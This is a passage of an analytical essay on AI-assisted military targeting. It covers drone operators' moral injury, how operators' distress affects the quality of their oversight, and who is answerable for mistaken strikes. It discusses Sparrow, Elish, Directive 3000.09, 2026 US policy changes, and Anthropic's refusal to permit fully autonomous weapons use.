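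|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching a target's daily life, and seeing attacks one cannot stop | Finding out after a strike that the victim was a civilian | Having little first-hand knowledge with which to justify the strike |
| Target selection | Part of the choice of whom to attack | Approving the attack | More targets per shift, and responsibility for choices one could not check |
| Engagement | Firing the weapon and guiding it to the target | Having approved or launched the attack | Being unable to stop it when a child appears |
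| Damage assessment | Seeing the wounded and the dead | Hearing about civilian deaths from an inquiry or the news | Not knowing what happened, or finding out years later |

Delegating surveillance would spare analysts many hours of distressing video. The benefit for the people who carry out the strike is less clear. A crew that has watched a man build bombs for a week has good reason to believe that he was a legitimate target, while a supervisor who saw only the system's label may have no evidence to reassure them when doubts arise later.

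Delegating target selection seems the least likely to protect supervisors from moral injury. They still approve the attack, so they can still feel that they killed someone, but they have less evidence that the target was the right person. Faster selection also tends to lead to more strikes and less time to check each target.

The argument that delegation protects operators is more convincing for engagement. The sensor operator has to watch the target until the missile hits, and *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* notes that many sensor operators join straight from high school, some at 17. Software that guides the missile would relieve them of a task that few people would want to give a teenager. But a sensor operator can sometimes steer a missile away at the last moment. If the software cannot recognise a child, or the supervisor cannot interrupt it, delegation replaces the distress of guiding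 the missile with that of watching helplessly.

Damage assessment exposes crews to some of the worst sights. Bryant watched on an infrared camera as a man who had lost a leg bled to death and his body cooled to the colour of the ground. Software that compares images from before and after a strike could spare people such scenes, but it would not reduce the harm to those who are hit. A supervisor who doesn't see the results may also not learn that the target was wrong.

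### A toy model of exposure

A simple model helps to show how these changes could offset one another. Let a supervisor's exposure over some period be:

exposure = number of strikes × chance per strike of a harmful event the supervisor learns of × felt responsibility

A harmful event might be the death of a civilian. Felt responsibility runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). All the numbers here are invented, and the result measures exposure but does not predict how many people will suffer moral injury.

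Suppose an operator takes part in ten strikes, each with a 0.2 chance of a harmful event, and feels fully responsible. Exposure is 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2. If software halves the chance of a harmful event but quadruples the number of strikes, exposure doubles to 40 × 0.1 × 1 = 4. If working with the software also halves felt responsibility, exposure falls back to 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.

In this example, the supervisor's exposure stays the same if felt responsibility falls by half, and rises if it falls by less. Whenever the number of strikes quadruples, the chance of a harmful event per strike multiplied by felt responsibility must fall to a quarter to keep exposure the same. A weapon that cut the chance to 0.05 would do this with no change in felt responsibility.

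In Caspar's experiments, people who only passed on an order rated themselves 56 per cent responsible. If supervisors felt the same way, exposure would be 40 × 0.1 × 0.56 = 2.24, slightly higher than before the software was introduced. This is only an illustration, since we have no reason to expect a rating about mild electric shocks to carry over to lethal strikes.

The result also depends on whether one counts exposure per person or for the whole force. Before the software, 40 strikes would have required four operators, each with an exposure of 2, for a total of 8. One supervisor who now handles all 40 and feels fully responsible has an exposure of 4, which is half the earlier total but twice what each operator had. Scharre could therefore be right that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury, even if the job became worse for those who still do it.

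This benefit disappears if the force carries out many more strikes. Riesen answers the objection that safer wars would be easier to start by saying that the objection applies to every technology that protects soldiers and needs better evidence. But the number of strikes can also rise once a war has begun, because software finds more targets.

The model leaves out betrayal and helplessness. If felt responsibility is zero, the formula gives zero exposure, but an officer who feels blameless can still be furious with the commanders who supplied a faulty system. A loss of control that reduces a supervisor's guilt may also make them feel more helpless. One could add a term for each, but researchers have no measurements from which to estimate their size.

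The model also treats two events with half the responsibility as equal to one event with full responsibility. If Riesen is right that the burden rises faster than the blame, the two events would be easier to bear than the one. The formula makes exposure proportional to the number of strikes, although that number did not predict negative reactions in the study of 74 crew members.

### Less wrong or less felt

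The chance in the model depends on both whether a harmful event happens and whether the supervisor learns of it, so very different strikes can produce the same exposure.

| Situation | Strikes | Harmful events | Events the supervisor learns of | Felt responsibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer errors, same pace | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer errors, faster pace, less felt responsibility | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
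| Same error rate, faster pace, half the events unseen, less felt responsibility | 40 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the second row, exposure falls because the strikes harm fewer people. Molendijk says that soldiers may find it easier to stand behind a precise strike with no innocent casualties. This possibility is the best reason to hope that autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury, but it depends on the weapons being more accurate and on commanders not using them to attack many more targets.

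In the last row, the supervisor's exposure is the same as before the software, although four times as many harmful events occur. If felt responsibility fell further, to 0.25, exposure would be 1, as in the second row, which has a single harmful event. A military that looked only at its own staff's distress might count the two cases as equally successful.

The supervisor's relief may also be temporary. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that troops killing from a distance may feel detached at the time and come to terms with what they did only long after their service, if at all. An officer who approved hundreds of targets without seeing the results could learn about those results years later, from a journalist or a court.

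To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow supervisors for years and compare their moral injury scores with independent records of whom their strikes killed. They would also need to know what each supervisor had been told. Without records of the deaths, a low score could come from a unit whose weapons rarely hit the wrong people or from one whose supervisors rarely find out.

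## How operators' moral state affects the quality of oversight

A supervisor who learns that a strike they approved last week killed a family must still review tomorrow's targets. Guilt could make them check more carefully, or leave them too tired and distracted to check well. A supervisor who feels no guilt because software did most of the work may see little reason to check at all.

### Counting what supervisors get right and wrong

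A military could judge oversight by measuring both the share of wrong proposals that supervisors reject and the share of good proposals they reject, since neither rate is informative alone. It could also measure how long supervisors spend on each proposal and how often they dissent by refusing, asking for a delay or reporting a concern.

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, combines the two rates. If H is the share of wrong proposals that a supervisor rejects and F is the share of good ones, the supervisor's ability to tell them apart is

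d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A supervisor who rejects proposals at random has a d′ of 0. The invented figures below show how four supervisors might handle 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong.

| Supervisor | Wrong proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | d′ | Wrong targets approved | Good targets refused |
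|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and engaged | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 20 | 90 |
| Afraid of another mistake | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | 5 | 288 |
| Exhausted | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 40 | 180 |
| Detached | 40% | 1% | 2.1 | 60 | 9 |

The frightened and detached supervisors can tell good proposals from bad as well as the rested one can, but they differ in how readily they refuse. The exhausted supervisor is worse at telling them apart, so approves more wrong targets and refuses more good ones. Sleep might help the exhausted supervisor but would do little for the detached one. In real people these effects would overlap, since someone who has stopped caring will probably also stop looking at the evidence, which would lower their d′ too.

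### Distress, anger and mistreatment

In 2006, a US Army team asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq how they treated civilians. About 10 per cent said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property when it was not necessary, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Such mistreatment was almost twice as common among soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of fighting or showed signs of a mental health problem.

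The Army found a similar pattern when it repeated the survey in 2007. Among junior male soldiers nine months into their deployment, an estimated 19.1 per cent of those with a mental health problem had damaged property unnecessarily, against 9.9 per cent of those without one. The figures for insulting or cursing civilians were 48.4 and 26.5 per cent. These estimates are adjusted for the time soldiers spent outside their base, where they were more likely to meet civilians.

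But soldiers with mental health problems had often seen more fighting, which could explain both the problems and the mistreatment. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) used an anonymous survey of 421 soldiers from one infantry brigade to try to separate the effects of combat from those of mental health problems. Of the 42 soldiers who screened positive for PTSD, eight (19 per cent) had mistreated a non-combatant or damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 20 of the other 379 (5 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, rank and other differences, PTSD was no longer associated with mistreatment, but combat exposure still was. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7 per cent, so a ten-point difference would roughly double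 them.

Warner and colleagues concluded that intense combat was associated with unethical conduct and that PTSD was not. Their data can't fully support the conclusion about PTSD, because only 28 soldiers admitted to mistreatment, too few to separate the effects of several overlapping problems. After adjustment, soldiers with symptoms of depression had nearly three times the odds of mistreatment, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The analysis also left out anger, guilt and shame.

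Anger may matter more than PTSD here. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* found that 40 per cent of the soldiers it studied after their return from Iraq reported killing or being responsible for killing, and that killing predicted anger, alcohol abuse and PTSD symptoms even after adjustment for combat exposure. Together with the 2006 survey, this suggests that killing makes some soldiers angrier and that angry soldiers treat civilians worse. However, the two findings come from different groups of soldiers, and showing that one leads to the other would require following the same people over time.

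Anger's effect on a supervisor, who rarely meets a civilian, is harder to predict. It might make them quicker to approve a strike on people they blame for a friend's death. Anger at commanders who supplied faulty software might instead make them refuse more often, or stop caring about the work. The Iraq surveys can't distinguish these possibilities because they measured what soldiers did to people in front of them.

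Leadership may also affect whether operators act on their feelings. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Major General Pollock, then the acting surgeon general, credited good leaders with stopping soldiers from acting on "a bad thought". A distressed operator in a well-led unit might therefore supervise better than a healthy operator in a poorly led one.

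### Tired supervisors

The soldiers in the 2007 survey slept 5.6 hours a night on average and said they needed 6.4. Those who were even one hour short were more likely to report that stress or emotional problems had made them work less carefully. An estimated 23.1 per cent of junior soldiers who were two hours short screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress, compared with 11.7 per cent of those who got enough sleep. Poor sleep may have caused some of these problems, but the problems may also have kept soldiers awake.

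Junior soldiers who lacked sleep also reported more accidents and mistakes caused by sleepiness, but officers who lacked sleep did not. The survey team suspected that officers underestimated the effect, since laboratory studies have found that losing even a little sleep each night makes performance progressively worse. This matters for strikes because officers usually approve them, and a tired officer who doesn't feel impaired has no reason to hand the next review to someone else.

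Surveys have found that exhaustion and poor sleep are common among drone crews, but they measured symptoms, not missed errors. Tired crews probably miss more errors, especially when they have to watch a screen for hours while little happens.

The effect of guilt on oversight is harder to predict. An operator who keeps remembering a dead child may lose track of what is on the screen. The same memory could instead make them zoom in on every small figure near a target, or refuse so many strikes that commanders stop listening. The Iraq surveys did not measure guilt, so they provide no evidence of which effect is more common.

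### Supervisors who feel nothing

The opposite danger is that software distances people from the harm they do. Mary Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that a screen for making decisions that can hurt people may act as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users separate themselves ethically from their actions. She thought the problem would be worse if users saw the software as a legitimate authority, because they could then displace responsibility onto it in the way Bandura described.

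She warns about design, and the experiments on felt responsibility support only part of her argument. Cadets with an AI adviser said they felt less responsible, but people who commanded a robot felt at least as responsible as those who commanded a human. Software seems more likely to buffer people from feeling responsible when it proposes an action than when it only carries one out.

Some American military leaders similarly worry that Project Maven's screens look so much like video games that soldiers might apply "game ethics" in place of their own, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, which cites Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The drone crew members Campo interviewed all rejected the comparison with games, but they had watched their targets on video. An officer who sees only symbols and coordinates has fewer reminders that the targets are people.

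The website also quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The quotation describes poor oversight, though outsiders still dispute how typical such reviews were. It is less clear that the officer was detached, because the complaint shows they had noticed that something was wrong. They may have approved targets quickly because of the workload, and making an officer in that position feel worse would not give them more time.

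### Losing the skill of moral judgement

Without practice, even a conscientious supervisor may lose the ability to judge well. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that automated warfare could cause this moral deskilling across the military profession. Keeping a human on the loop would not remove the danger.

The commander and lawyer on a Reaper drone strike may spend hours arguing about one building. They hear the analysts disagree, ask for another look and later see what the missile hit. An officer who approves a ranked list of targets may do none of these things. After a few years, the officer could still know the laws of war by heart but be poor at noticing when a case doesn't fit them.

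This is plausible, but it needs a test that follows officers over several years. Many forms of automation leave people with the hard cases, which could give them more practice at moral judgement. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that technology can also improve moral skills, though she thinks market and cultural forces currently make this less likely. Software might improve these skills if it showed an officer the evidence against a target and asked for a decision before revealing its own. The political theorist Elke Schwarz emphasises a different obstacle in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. She draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines and people work on very different time scales, and connects this mismatch with the "de-skilled moral agent". Officers may have no time to practise moral judgement if the machine sets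 the pace.

### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons would make one kind of atrocity more likely, in which organisations classify people and kill them methodically. People who defend these weapons often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, fear or revenge. Renic and Schwarz agree, but think this argument overlooks the colder, methodical kind.

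Renic and Schwarz base much of their argument on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation means that people treat an authority's approval as settling the moral question. Renic and Schwarz argue that operators may defer to a machine in the same way because it seems neutral and superior. Routinisation turns killing into a series of small procedures, so there are fewer moments when anyone would ask whether to go on. Dehumanisation makes the victim seem less than human, and it can also affect the perpetrator, who stops acting on their own values.

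One of their examples is the Vietnam War, in which American leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This rewarded soldiers for killing as many suspected enemies as possible, and they defined suspects very loosely. Another is the American drone programme. An intelligence source told a journalist that analysts stopped using a target's name and came to see the person as "just a 'selector'". Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become "too easy" to use and that he had needed to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

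These examples are good evidence that organised killing can loosen standards without anger, but they don't show that the people who did the killing felt nothing. In Vietnam, a calm policy at headquarters may have encouraged furious soldiers in the field. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme happened mainly in policy, while many accounts of the crews describe intimacy and strain. The studies of Reaper crews fit this. Detachment is therefore a greater risk for people who deal with targets as names and data, and targeting software puts more supervisors in that position.

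Renic and Schwarz claim that the processes involved in genocide can also weaken restraint in much milder cases. They do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. Whether these processes would weaken restraint in a particular unit depends on details such as how much time operators have and whether they can refuse.

Schwarz has since argued that the language of "responsible AI" makes the problem worse. Her September 2026 essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for "again" and "to pledge", and takes it to mean answering to another person. Much current work on responsible AI instead focuses on whether a system meets legal requirements. An officer could meet every requirement without thinking about the people in the targeted building.

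*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also distinguishes ethical judgement from compliance. It describes command decisions in which every option causes harm and so leaves a "moral residue". On this view, an officer who feels nothing after a lawful strike that killed a child has failed to understand what happened. This moral criticism is reasonable, but it does not establish that the officer catches fewer mistakes, since a detached accountant, for example, can be very good at finding errors.

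### The case for calm

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argues that machines could eventually behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. He relies partly on the Army's 2006 survey. Besides its figures on anger, he cites its findings that losing a team member was related to more ethical violations and that 17 per cent of soldiers and Marines thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. In his view, a robot would not seek revenge for a dead friend and, because it would not need to protect itself, could hold fire when unsure about a target.

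Stress can distort what people see as well as what they want to do. Arkin mentioned the crew of the USS Vincennes, who may have fitted new information to their belief that they were under attack. He expected that robots could avoid this and could also watch soldiers and report violations. These were hopes about future machines. Arkin described his work as very preliminary and listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems.

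His argument is about replacing soldiers, but part of it applies to people who supervise from a safe distance. A soldier at a checkpoint may have to decide within seconds whether a driver is about to kill them. A Reaper crew can wait for a child to leave, or call off the attack, without risking their own lives. This should make restraint easier when friendly troops are not in danger either.

But Arkin also concedes that technology enables "numbed killing", in which distance makes people less aware that they are killing human beings, so he doesn't argue that distance reliably improves human restraint. Distance also doesn't prevent people from seeing what they expect to see. Ethics Unwrapped describes a drone strike that killed ten civilians, after which the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as supporting an existing belief.

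Arkin and his critics are partly talking about different jobs. Replacing a frightened soldier with a reliable machine could prevent killings driven by anger or panic, if the machine could recognise civilians. Replacing analysts who discuss a target for two days would remove much less anger and much more deliberation. The Army's survey supports replacing the soldier better than replacing the analysts, because it covered troops fighting in Iraq rather than people working at screens far away.

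### Discomfort as a safeguard

If discomfort makes people stop and look again, technology that removes it also removes a check on the machine. The evidence that discomfort has this effect is mixed. In one of Caspar's experiments, people who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, though they rated their responsibility only afterwards. In Milgram's experiments, Fred Prozi was visibly upset but obeyed to the end, while Gretchen Brandt was calmer and refused to go on.

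Discomfort can also stop people from taking actions their commanders consider legitimate. Arkin cites Second World War interviews in which only 15 per cent of soldiers had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have questioned how these figures were gathered, and fear or confusion could explain some of the failure to fire. If the cause was moral reluctance, the soldiers were reluctant to shoot even enemy combatants, and they would resemble the supervisor in the earlier table who is afraid of another mistake.

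To be useful, discomfort would have to be a response to the particular strike. An operator who feels uneasy because washing is hanging outside a supposed weapons store has noticed evidence that civilians may live there. That unease should improve d′, the operator's ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones. Dreading every strike would only raise the number of refusals, because the dread is the same whatever the target.

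Very few operators seem to refuse outright. About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and some had hidden that they did so. Without knowing who the targets were, nobody can tell whether these refusals prevented mistakes. Operators may ask for more time more often than they refuse, and this is probably easier because they can do it without accusing anyone of planning an unlawful attack.

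Warner and colleagues' study of an infantry brigade provides some evidence on whether soldiers stop misconduct they witness. Before the brigade's ethics training, 34 of 397 soldiers said they had seen a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. If the 20 were among the 34, more than half of the witnesses intervened at least once. Soldiers were more reluctant to report each other. Only 36 per cent of the whole sample said they would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant, and 42 per cent for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

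Loyalty to comrades probably explains some of this reluctance, but an officer can reject a computer's proposal without betraying a friend. The officer may still feel disloyal to commanders who have praised the system or want more strikes.

Time at war may weaken this safeguard. Warner and colleagues report that soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved unethically more often and were less willing to report a team member for mistreating a non-combatant. This could reflect exhaustion, anger, stronger loyalty or getting used to mistreatment, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Getting used to mistreatment would be closest to what Renic and Schwarz fear.

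### What researchers have measured together

Researchers have measured parts of oversight and parts of distress, but mostly in different people.

| Measure of oversight | Evidence | Moral distress measured in the same people? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | Simulations by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues | No |
| Good proposals rejected | Kahn and colleagues, whose figure is probably too high | No |
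| Time spent on each target | One Israeli officer's account of 20 seconds | No |
| Dissent voiced | Campo on opting out; Warner and colleagues on stopping and reporting mistreatment | Partly |

Campo asked about both refusals and emotional reactions, but only four or five people had opted out, too few for a useful comparison. Warner and colleagues screened soldiers for PTSD and depression, but not moral injury, and tested whether either condition predicted mistreatment. They did not report whether distressed soldiers were more or less willing to speak up.

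A training exercise could measure both officers' moral distress and the quality of their oversight. Researchers could give officers the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, then ask them to review a long list of targets that includes known mistakes, timing each decision and recording every objection. Repeating the exercise over a year or two would help show whether distressed officers begin to miss more mistakes, or whether officers become distressed after learning what they missed.

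## Who is answerable, and what the rules require

When an officer approves a target that software proposed and the missile kills a family, somebody ought to answer for the deaths. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether anyone can fairly be held responsible. Governments have mostly stayed out of that argument and written rules about who must approve what.

Devitt notes that a person deserves blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and decided freely. Someone who acts on bad information does not deserve blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. To meet these conditions in practice, a supervisor needs time, information and the power to act. If a rule names an officer as the approver without providing these, investigators will know whom to punish, but the officer may not deserve it.

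### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, traces the idea of a responsibility gap to Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armies may kill in war only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
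2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for whom an autonomous weapon decides to kill.
3. The commander who sent the weapon cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks armies owe even their enemies someone who will take responsibility for their deaths, because killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin.

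He blames programmers for any carelessness but otherwise clears them, for two reasons. First, if the makers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever used it anyway accepted the risk. Second, the makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot predict everything it will do, much as parents cannot predict everything their grown children will do.

The commander is a harder case because armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow rejects treating autonomous weapons the same way, because a shell does not choose where to land. If a weapon really picks its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine whom it kills, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer for its choice.

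Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Nobody knows how to make a weapon suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who may act too independently for their officers to control but are too young to bear the full blame.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. People chose that drone's destination, trained its software and launched it with no means of calling it back. Investigators may never identify them, but that lack of evidence would not show that nobody deserves the blame.

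### Replies to Sparrow

The law of war can already hold commanders responsible for killings they did not choose. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This liability applies even though commanders do not directly control when a soldier fires, so Sparrow needs to show more than that the officer did not choose the victim.

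Devitt cites Miller, who in 2020 used this doctrine to specify what "meaningful human control" over weapons requires. Campaigners and many governments want people to keep such control, which means having enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force, but they disagree about how much is enough. Miller argues that commanders need enough control to prevent and suppress violations of the law. They must understand what the weapon is for and what it can't do, and limit where and for how long it operates. Where many civilians are present, they may also have to add human supervision or other controls.

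This standard is useful because it starts from a duty that commanders already have. But the doctrine is hard to apply to machines, because it makes commanders liable for crimes committed by people under them, and a machine cannot commit a crime. A defence lawyer could argue that there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The prosecution would then have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal, which is harder if the commander honestly believed the weapon would work.

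A person can be morally to blame without having committed a crime. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, in which a person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which a person fails to consider harm that was probable. An officer can foresee that a weapon will kill families without knowing which ones. If the officer uses software knowing that one in ten of its proposals is wrong, being unable to predict each mistake is a poor excuse. Not having asked about the error rate is also a poor excuse if the figures were available.

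The reply is weaker if the makers or senior commanders overstated how reliable the weapon was. The West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when it was described as well tested, which suggests how easily such claims could mislead an officer. A misled officer has a reasonable defence, and the blame belongs to whoever gave the assurance.

Calderonio's reply concerns the machine and uses the example of a car factory that runs without people, except that somebody must press a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. One day the robots find that a part is missing, make a substitute from other parts, and produce a car that differs from the design. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to blame the person who pressed the button for everything that follows, since that person could not foresee or control it. But Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they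 carried out a program that from the start allowed them to adapt and, unlike a living creature, they could not have refused to begin.

Critics answer that large AI models develop abilities that nobody programmed, so their actions may not all trace back to human instructions. Even if Calderonio is right, the argument mainly supports Sparrow's own view that the machine cannot bear the blame. It places responsibility on humans without showing which ones. On a drone team, for example, the person who presses the button may be a private who was told that the target was a fuel depot.

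Another reply is that responsibility belongs to many people and to the organisation they work for. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few bad or unstable soldiers when the causes lie in rules of engagement, standard procedures and the law itself. Crawford wants to treat the military organisation as a moral agent. Opponents object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Devitt accepts that the question is unsettled but points out that people do blame corporations and other organisations for harm.

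The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which Devitt also uses, adds the idea of role responsibility, which belongs to the person whose duty it was to deal with the problem. For the Minab school strike, that is whoever had to keep the target files current. That person may have been far from the decision to attack and may have had more power to prevent the deaths than the officer who approved the attack.

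Sharing responsibility this way could correct the habit of blaming the last person involved, but it could also leave every share so small that nobody has to do anything. An organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures, but only if it admits the mistake. The US military rejected the claim made by Barakat, the farm worker wounded in Syria.

Calderonio reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the responsibility gap, and that some deny it exists. Those who deny it seem mostly right about the systems now in use. People choose to deploy these systems, set their limits and can measure their errors, so somebody is usually to blame, though often not the supervisor.

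### Taking the blame without having control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would blame the supervisor anyway. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. They received much of the early blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand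 at high altitude, lost control within minutes.

The pilots and plant operators did make mistakes, but Elish argued that investigators and the press gave those mistakes too much weight compared with the design that led to them. A supervisor who misses an error after approving 200 good targets in a row might be in the same position.

The same strike could justify both Sparrow's fear that nobody could fairly take the blame and Elish's fear that somebody would take it unfairly. If the public wants a culprit and the fault is spread across a contractor, a database and a commander's schedule, the officer whose name is on the approval is the easiest person to blame.

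Devitt expects decent operators in impossible positions, the "cooked apples", to take such blame, while the people who build and maintain the decision systems may face little accountability. A medical example from the Covid pandemic shows how an operator can end up in such a position. Developers trained an AI system on scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sickest patients were more often lying down, so the system learned to treat lying down as a sign of serious illness. A doctor who saw only the risk score would have had no way to notice the error.

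Devitt concludes that people who cannot question a system's output are not well enough informed to be responsible for it, even if they are formally in or on the loop. What they need to know depends on the software, and it can be a lot to expect of an officer on a night shift. If the software labels objects, they must be able to tell when it has mislabelled one. If it combines phone records and thermal images into a theory about who is meeting in a house, they must know the unusual cases in which such theories go wrong.

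The moral crumple zone, in which a human supervisor takes the blame for a system's failure, is still a prediction and has not been measured in strikes that used AI. After the Minab strike, officials first blamed outdated data, not an individual officer. That spared the supervisors, but it left the victims' families with no one who answered for the strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 revision left this unchanged, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person does not have to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon and the area, and then have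 no further part in the attack.

The directive is more specific about the control people must have over a weapon. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

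The directive's requirements on information help operators less than they seem to. Screens must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give "transparent feedback on system status". This shows an operator whether the weapon is searching or attacking, but not why the software classified a building as a barracks. Another clause requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, which would have been valuable for a file as old as the one on the Minab school. But those personnel might be engineers who examine the system once a year rather than the operators who use it.

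These provisions set no minimum time for a person to review a target. People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care", but an officer can hardly take care over a decision that must be made in seconds.

The toughest requirement is a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets triggers a new review.

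Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this requirement, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for missile defence makes sense, because the crew has seconds to act and the usual target is a machine. But a rule with this exemption would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which aircraft with people inside were mistaken for missiles.

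Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

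### The changes of 2026

The rewrite the president ordered in June was due around September 3, 2026. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about adopting AI quickly. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to bring in the newest commercial models without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and orders new testing methods and training.

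Under its section on accountability, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The section doesn't cover who answers for a mistaken strike.

The order's definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action, is more promising. If the new directive applied this to the people who approve targets, they would have to find out what their strikes did, which is one of the best ways to spot a recurring error. It would also expose them to more of the knowledge that troubles drone crews. The order does not require the directive to go this far.

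Some members of Congress want tighter rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June about the rewrite and asked whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter more for supervisors than any change to the rules for drones, because it would cover the software that proposes targets. The bill is only a draft, and bringing software under the directive would not by itself give anyone more time to check a target.

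The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and plan to send the president their choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes.

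The memo describes the mission as building cheap unmanned forces at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The parts Vincent quotes do not mention human judgement, though a one-page memo about deadlines might well leave it out. The command could make responsibility clearer by putting one general in charge. It also plans career fields for robotics, which might produce supervisors who know their systems well. Neither would help an officer much if the command measured success by the number of targets hit.

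### Anthropic's refusal

A contract dispute raised the question of whether an AI model's maker should have a say in how the military uses it. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

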